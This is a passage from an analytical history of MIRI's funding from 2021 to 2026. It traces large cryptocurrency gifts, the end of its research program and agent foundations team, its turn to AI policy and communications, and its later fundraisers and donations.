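Less than five months after announcing the failure, MIRI received its two largest gifts from individuals up to then. *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) reports that an anonymous investor gave 3,001 units of MKR, a cryptocurrency whose holders help run the MakerDAO project, and that MIRI sold them for $15,592,829. On 12 May, Vitalik Buterin made an unexpected gift of 1,050 Ether, worth $4,378,159.

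MIRI wrote at the time that the anonymous investor had also given it $1.01 million in Ether in 2017. But MIRI's list of its largest donors attributes the 2017 gift to a different anonymous investor.

The investor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of the gift a year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5,592,829 became available in 2025. MIRI's *May 2021 Newsletter* (2021) compared this schedule to a multi-year grant. The published terms did not restrict what MIRI could spend the money on.

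The table estimates whether the limit held back MIRI's spending. It shows MIRI's net assets minus the part of the gift that was still locked, assuming MIRI used the full $2.5 million each year.

| End of year | Net assets ($M) | Still locked ($M) | Remainder ($M) | Spending in the next year ($M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 29.61 | 13.09 | 16.52 | 5.33 |
| 2022 | 23.76 | 10.59 | 13.17 | 6.88 |
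| 2023 | 19.66 | 8.09 | 11.57 | 6.51 |
| 2024 | 15.24 | 5.59 | 9.65 | 7.66 |

The remainder was always more than MIRI spent in the following year, even before the next part of the gift became available, so the restriction did not force MIRI to spend less. The part released each year covered between 36% and 47% of MIRI's spending until 2024, and the restriction preserved $5.6 million for 2025. It would have stopped MIRI from spending the whole gift on a rapid expansion, but there is no sign that MIRI wanted one.

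MIRI did not say why either donor gave so much just after its main research had failed. The two donors may have trusted MIRI's staff to find something better, or they may have had much more to give. Both gave cryptocurrency, and MIRI has observed that donors with links to cryptocurrency tend to support the institute in boom years.

### Two years of regrouping

MIRI's spending fell from $7.72 million in 2020 to $5.33 million in 2022, while its runway rose to about four and a half years. MIRI later said it had not needed a fundraiser because of the gifts of 2020 and 2021 and because of its "scaled-back alignment research ambitions", which left it with less research to fund.

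In 2021 and 2022 MIRI looked for more promising plans, discussed AI risk with researchers elsewhere, and gave smaller-scale support to agent foundations and what remained of the 2017 program. It also helped set up a shared workspace for other AI safety groups, including Redwood Research. MIRI often sent job candidates to Redwood if they did not fit MIRI's own unusual research roles.

MIRI's leaders also wrote at length about why they thought the world was in serious danger. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that he saw no way to escape it through hard work alone. He and Soares had stopped focusing on technical research because they knew of no new direction that seemed promising enough. They thought MIRI's existing projects were producing some results, but too slowly to matter before general AI arrived.

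MIRI's staff said they lacked people with promising ideas. They wanted funding to go to anyone whose idea had even a slim chance of working, whether at MIRI or elsewhere, but they rarely found such people. They also wanted executives who could run large projects mostly on their own. Yudkowsky had several ideas the staff thought worth trying, but he had nobody who could lead them without his constant guidance.

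A similar shortage of suitable mathematicians had limited how much money MIRI could use until its 2017 program created work for engineers. When MIRI gave up that program, it lost its best way to spend money on research.

MIRI's budgeting fits this account. According to the same MIRI employee, the organization first asks whether a project is worth doing and then how to find the resources, since it does not usually have a fixed sum to divide among competing projects. It has a core administration to pay for, a pool of money it can use fairly freely, and allies who might fund a particular project if the pool runs short. The employee also said that projects at MIRI have a chance only if someone with a clear and ambitious vision takes charge. By this account, more money would not have produced a research program in 2021, because nobody had one they wanted to lead.

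In 2024, a pseudonymous user named Roko asked on the Effective Altruism Forum what MIRI had done in the past twelve months. Roko wrote that MIRI had 11 people on its payroll and about $20 million in assets at the end of 2022, and that its website showed little recent work. The staff count may be too low, since MIRI spent $5.33 million in 2022. A member of MIRI's communications team replied with a short list of current work, and said that MIRI had looked quiet in 2024 largely because it was busy changing direction.

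MIRI did not need donations in these years, so it had less reason to explain itself. It ran no fundraising appeals, and it published no newsletter between July 2022 and April 2024. It still published a great deal about the danger of AI, but it told the public much less than before about how it was using its money.

### Policy and communications first

MIRI resumed its newsletter with the *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), which reported that the organization's top priority was now "broad public communication and policy change". MIRI had made the change during 2023, and Bourgon, who became chief executive that year, explained it in a strategy update in early 2024. MIRI wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress toward AI more capable than people until humanity understood how to build it safely. If governments were not ready for that, MIRI wanted them to prepare an "off switch", the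 legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or pause the whole field later.

One reason Bourgon gave was that MIRI had become more pessimistic about technical research, partly because OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. In a poll that autumn, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until general AI. One researcher's estimate of 52 years pulled the average up to 14.6.

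MIRI had also become more hopeful about policy, because policymakers and the public had reacted more reasonably to warnings about extinction than its staff expected. An article by Yudkowsky calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs was the most-read page on *Time* magazine's website for a week. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had warned publicly about the danger. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum on AI that Bourgon attended, the majority leader opened by asking participants how likely they thought doomsday was.

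Bourgon still thought policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but he preferred them because every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work.

One MIRI staff member disagreed with the order of priorities. They argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium and long term, and that MIRI should use it to support regulation, for example by working out how to measure whether an AI system is safe. They also expected influencing AI companies and building a scientific consensus to achieve more in the next one to three years than new laws would.

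Some supporters worried that MIRI might be poorly suited to politics because it had recruited people for technical ability. One predicted that it would have little political influence but would succeed in discouraging people from doing technical research.

The stated reasons for the change do not include money. MIRI's status as a tax-exempt charity limits its political work, which in one way made the new strategy harder to carry out with the donations it already had. MIRI also did not know who would pay for the strategy in the long run, and at the end of 2024 it still could not tell whether the funders who had supported its technical research in 2019 would support communications and policy.

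The new work may have been easier to raise money for. MIRI pointed out that extinction from AI was attracting more attention, and that the argument for its new strategy was simpler and less technical than the argument for its research. But it wrote this after choosing the strategy, and it thought the new work might also prove harder to fund, in which case it would have to "drastically change" its plans.

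### The end of the agent foundations team

The clearest loss came when MIRI (2024) announced in its June newsletter that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month to become independent researchers. MIRI praised their work but said that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, no longer expected this kind of research to produce significant results in time.

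MIRI's leaders had also considered giving the team a different focus or putting it under fiscal sponsorship, in which a charity handles the legal and administrative side of a project that raises its own money. MIRI already had a similar arrangement with AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Under sponsorship, the team would have directed its own research and relied on donations made specifically for it.

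MIRI turned down this second option, which is good evidence against a financial motive, because sponsorship would have taken most of the research team's cost off its budget. The best case for a financial motive is that early in 2024 MIRI expected its reserves to fall below its two-year target within months, and it was hiring for its new teams. Closing the research team would have freed some money for them.

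When the newsletter appeared on Less Wrong, one reader asked why an organization that wanted a pause in AI would not at least sponsor the research that people were supposed to do during the pause. A MIRI staff member replied that MIRI's leaders did not have enough combined hope in agent foundations to want to keep supporting it themselves (MIRI, 2024). The staff member thought it was good that the research existed, and said that MIRI still paid for some other technical AI safety work. Nothing in this exchange suggests that MIRI could not afford the team, and it had nearly $20 million in net assets at the start of that year.

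But the researchers now had to worry about money. In August Abram Demski, one of the best-known members of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not secured any funding. The decision to close the team, and later job and grant applications, had taken up much of his research time that year. He planned to continue working on agent foundations, mainly on when one intelligent system can trust another, and set up a page on Patreon, where supporters could pay him monthly.

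Several readers signed up to support Demski on Patreon, including one at $500 a month, but another reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest level he first offered to earn a salary. Demski did not expect Patreon to become his main income. He said he would rather have money from people who valued his work than regularly justify it in grant applications, which MIRI's general support had mostly spared him from doing.

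Looking back on the years of secrecy, Demski still thought some research should be private, but working in secret had left him feeling somewhat burned out. MIRI had always assumed that something would happen if its researchers found a good enough result, but he had never been clear about what. He also thought secret research moved more slowly because it received less feedback, whereas Soares had thought in 2018 that privacy would help the research. Demski's criticism deserves some weight because he had worked under the policy for years, though he wrote it just after losing his job.

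Other people tried to find the researchers somewhere else to work. One supporter had drafted an open letter against MIRI's decision, but changed his mind after talking to the team. He concluded that they would be better off in an organization that believed in their work, where they could raise their own money and control their own budget. A new group called AFFINE (Agent Foundations Field Network) applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several of the researchers, but received only relatively small amounts. It then looked as if the researchers would mostly have to apply for money individually.

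When MIRI stopped paying for its agent foundations research, the work did not attract enough outside money to keep the team together. MIRI had therefore spent years using its general support to fund work that other funders were not eager to support. The MIRI employee who called the later research push a failure considered the agent foundations team one of MIRI's clear successes, because its ideas had become basic to how people in the field discuss agency.

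### Two years of reserves

MIRI had planned a fundraiser for late 2024, which would have been its first since 2019, but canceled it because it expected to end the year with about $16 million, enough for just over two years. It had spent less than expected, and the stocks and bonds that made up most of its reserves had done well. MIRI still invited donations and asked potential donors to get in touch, because it wanted an early sign of whether it could pay for larger communications and governance teams.

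One reader complained that the appeal barely mentioned what MIRI had done that year. A member of the communications team agreed, and thought it reasonable for donors to wait for a proper appeal the following year. MIRI had been hiring, moving to a larger office and preparing long projects.

The largest of those projects was a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list in 2025. MIRI said the book had cost far more to produce and promote than it had earned. MIRI had expected to spend $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025, but spent $7.66 million.

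### The fundraiser of December 2025

By December 2025 MIRI wanted to raise $6 million to restore two years of reserves. Donors would have to give $4.4 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund would add up to $1.6 million by matching the first donations dollar for dollar. MIRI would lose any of the $1.6 million that donors did not match. It also set a higher target of $10 million, which would let it hire and start projects much faster without its reserves falling below two years.

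The budget for 2026 shows how far the organization had moved from its old research. Its middle estimate was about $8 million, though growth could push the figure above $10 million:

| Part of the budget | Estimate for 2026 ($M) | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Outreach | 3.2 | The communications team and its projects, and some governance work |
| Operations | 2.6 | Administration and other running costs |
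| Research | 2.3 | Mostly governance research, with a small amount of technical safety work |

(The parts add up to slightly more than $8 million because of rounding.)

MIRI's governance researchers were studying how countries could monitor the computer chips that AI companies use and drafting an international agreement to halt the race toward more capable AI. MIRI still called this research, but it had little to do with how to build a safe system.

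Money now limited how many people MIRI would hire, though the roles it wanted to fill came from the strategy it had already chosen. Its communications team had about seven people, and MIRI wrote that it did not know whether it would add one or two more or many, "in part due to funding constraints". It wanted someone to follow developments in AI, someone to measure which arguments persuaded people, and someone to keep in touch with allies and journalists.

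Some readers of the appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum wanted more evidence that earlier money had been well spent. One asked which projects had succeeded, how MIRI knew, what each had cost, and what this implied about future projects. This reader argued that donors could reasonably expect MIRI to answer, since other organizations with changeable plans had to.

The MIRI employee who replied said that the organization was mainly looking for donors who would pay for a range of unusual experiments, most of which would fail, without a detailed justification for each one. This would let MIRI change its plans quickly. The employee thought that people who wanted to buy a specific, known result should give less to MIRI. MIRI had relied on the same kind of trust from donors when it kept its research secret, although it now published most of its work.

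Individual donors gave $1,802,437, enough to claim the full match. The total of $3,402,437 was 57% of the target. More than 70% of the individual donations arrived on or after 25 December, including $582,427 on the last day of the year.

MIRI called its 2025 fundraiser its strongest ever, which is true only if matching funds are included. It raised $2.5 million in December 2017, about $700,000 more than individuals gave in 2025. The two fundraisers had almost the same number of donors, about 350 and 358. MIRI attributed part of the difficulty of raising money in 2025 to falling cryptocurrency prices.

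MIRI had wanted to know who would support its new strategy, and the results gave a partial answer. About 155 previous donors provided 62% of the individual donations, and about 195 new donors provided the rest. Together they gave much less than MIRI wanted.

### The gifts of 2026

After its fundraiser fell short, MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 raising money. In January an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser. Shortly afterward, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave MIRI $10 million. This was its second-largest gift, after the MKR donation of 2021.

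The anonymous donor was probably the Ethereum investor whom MIRI lists among its largest contributors, with the date 2026. If so, cryptocurrency wealth again helped make up for a disappointing fundraising appeal.

If MIRI began with the $10 million in reserves it had forecast for the end of 2025, the fundraiser and the two later gifts would bring the total to

$10 million + $3.4 million + $2.9 million + $10 million = $26.3 million.

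At $8 million a year, this would last about 3.3 years. MIRI said the money would make it much more confident about hiring and carrying out ambitious plans.

Since then MIRI has published more policy memos and started AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis about AI. It had said in December that it needed someone to follow AI developments, and it began following them after the new gifts arrived. By September 2026 it had apparently not announced another fundraiser, and it had little financial need for one.

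### Open Philanthropy after 2020

Moskovitz's gift came from the same fortune as the earlier grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), MIRI's largest institutional funder. According to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, he and his wife, Cari Tuna, launched Open Philanthropy, and their fortune has provided most of its money. But MIRI credited the gift to Moskovitz himself and did not suggest that Coefficient Giving had reviewed or recommended it.

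Neither MIRI nor Open Philanthropy appears to have announced any general support after the two-year grant of 2020. One figure leaves a little doubt. In April 2026 MIRI's *Top Contributors* gave Open Philanthropy's lifetime total as $15,925,143. Its four known general support grants and the $150,000 for retraining add up to

$500,000 + $3,750,000 + $150,000 + $2,652,500 + $7,703,750 = $14,756,250.

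This leaves about $1.17 million unexplained, or more if MIRI credited part of the 2020 grant to other funders. MIRI's totals include any matching money a gift attracted, which might explain some of the difference. Open Philanthropy may also have made smaller grants for particular projects.

Open Philanthropy's funding must have fallen far below its old level, because MIRI received $3.4 million in donations and grants from all sources between 2022 and 2024, less than Open Philanthropy alone had given it in 2020.

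Neither side seems to have explained publicly why the large grants stopped. MIRI has said only that it did not need to raise money because of the support it received in 2020 and 2021. Open Philanthropy later said in general terms that it would apply a higher standard to grants that took up the limited attention of Good Ventures, the foundation that funded most of its grants. That may have affected MIRI, but a simpler explanation is that at the end of 2021 MIRI had more than four years of runway and no main research program, so a funder that gave half or more of its budget would have had little reason to renew.

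The end of these grants did not cause MIRI's retreat from research. Soares announced that the 2017 program had failed while Open Philanthropy's money was still arriving, and the gifts MIRI received in 2021 were worth more than all of Open Philanthropy's known grants combined.

### Whether MIRI could have changed course without the gifts

Even if money did not decide what MIRI worked on, its reserves let it stop its main project, spend years looking for another, and take on a different mission without closing. Subtracting the two gifts of 2021 from MIRI's income, while leaving its spending unchanged, gives a rough estimate of how much they contributed to this.

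| Year | Income without the two gifts ($M) | Spending ($M) | Reserves left at year end ($M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | | | 9.56 |
| 2021 | 5.59 | 6.81 | 8.34 |
| 2022 | 1.91 | 5.33 | 4.92 |
| 2023 | 1.86 | 6.88 | −0.10 |

Without the gifts, MIRI would have run out of money at about the end of 2023, just as it was beginning its new work. The table leaves out MIRI's 2022 investment losses, much of which were on money it had only because of the gifts. It also leaves out any spending cuts or appeals for donations, though MIRI would surely have tried one or the other.

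A fundraising appeal in 2021 or 2022 would have been difficult because MIRI's leaders had just given up their main research, had nothing to replace it, and were telling the public that they saw little hope. They could still have run a much smaller organization. MIRI had survived on less than $1 million in 2013 and less than $2 million in 2016, and its most loyal donors might have paid for a few people to think and write. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* and the public reaction to it helped persuade MIRI to change its strategy, and neither depended on a large staff.

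The gifts had a stronger effect on what MIRI did next. It began hiring communications and governance staff in 2023 and held no fundraiser for the new strategy until the end of 2025. From 2023 to 2025 it spent about $21 million and received about $4 million in donations and grants. Most of the difference came from its reserves, which came largely from the 2021 gifts. Those donors had given when MIRI still described itself as a research organization, but they had not restricted how their gifts could be used, so the money helped pay for a campaign to stop AI development.

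Having so much money may also have delayed some decisions. After MIRI began to scale back its research, it kept the agent foundations team for another three and a half years, while Soares and Yudkowsky became steadily more pessimistic about that kind of work. A poorer organization might have had to decide sooner whether to keep the team. If MIRI had cut the team sooner, the researchers would have lost their jobs earlier, but they might have looked for new funders before MIRI's leaders concluded that agent foundations work would come too late.
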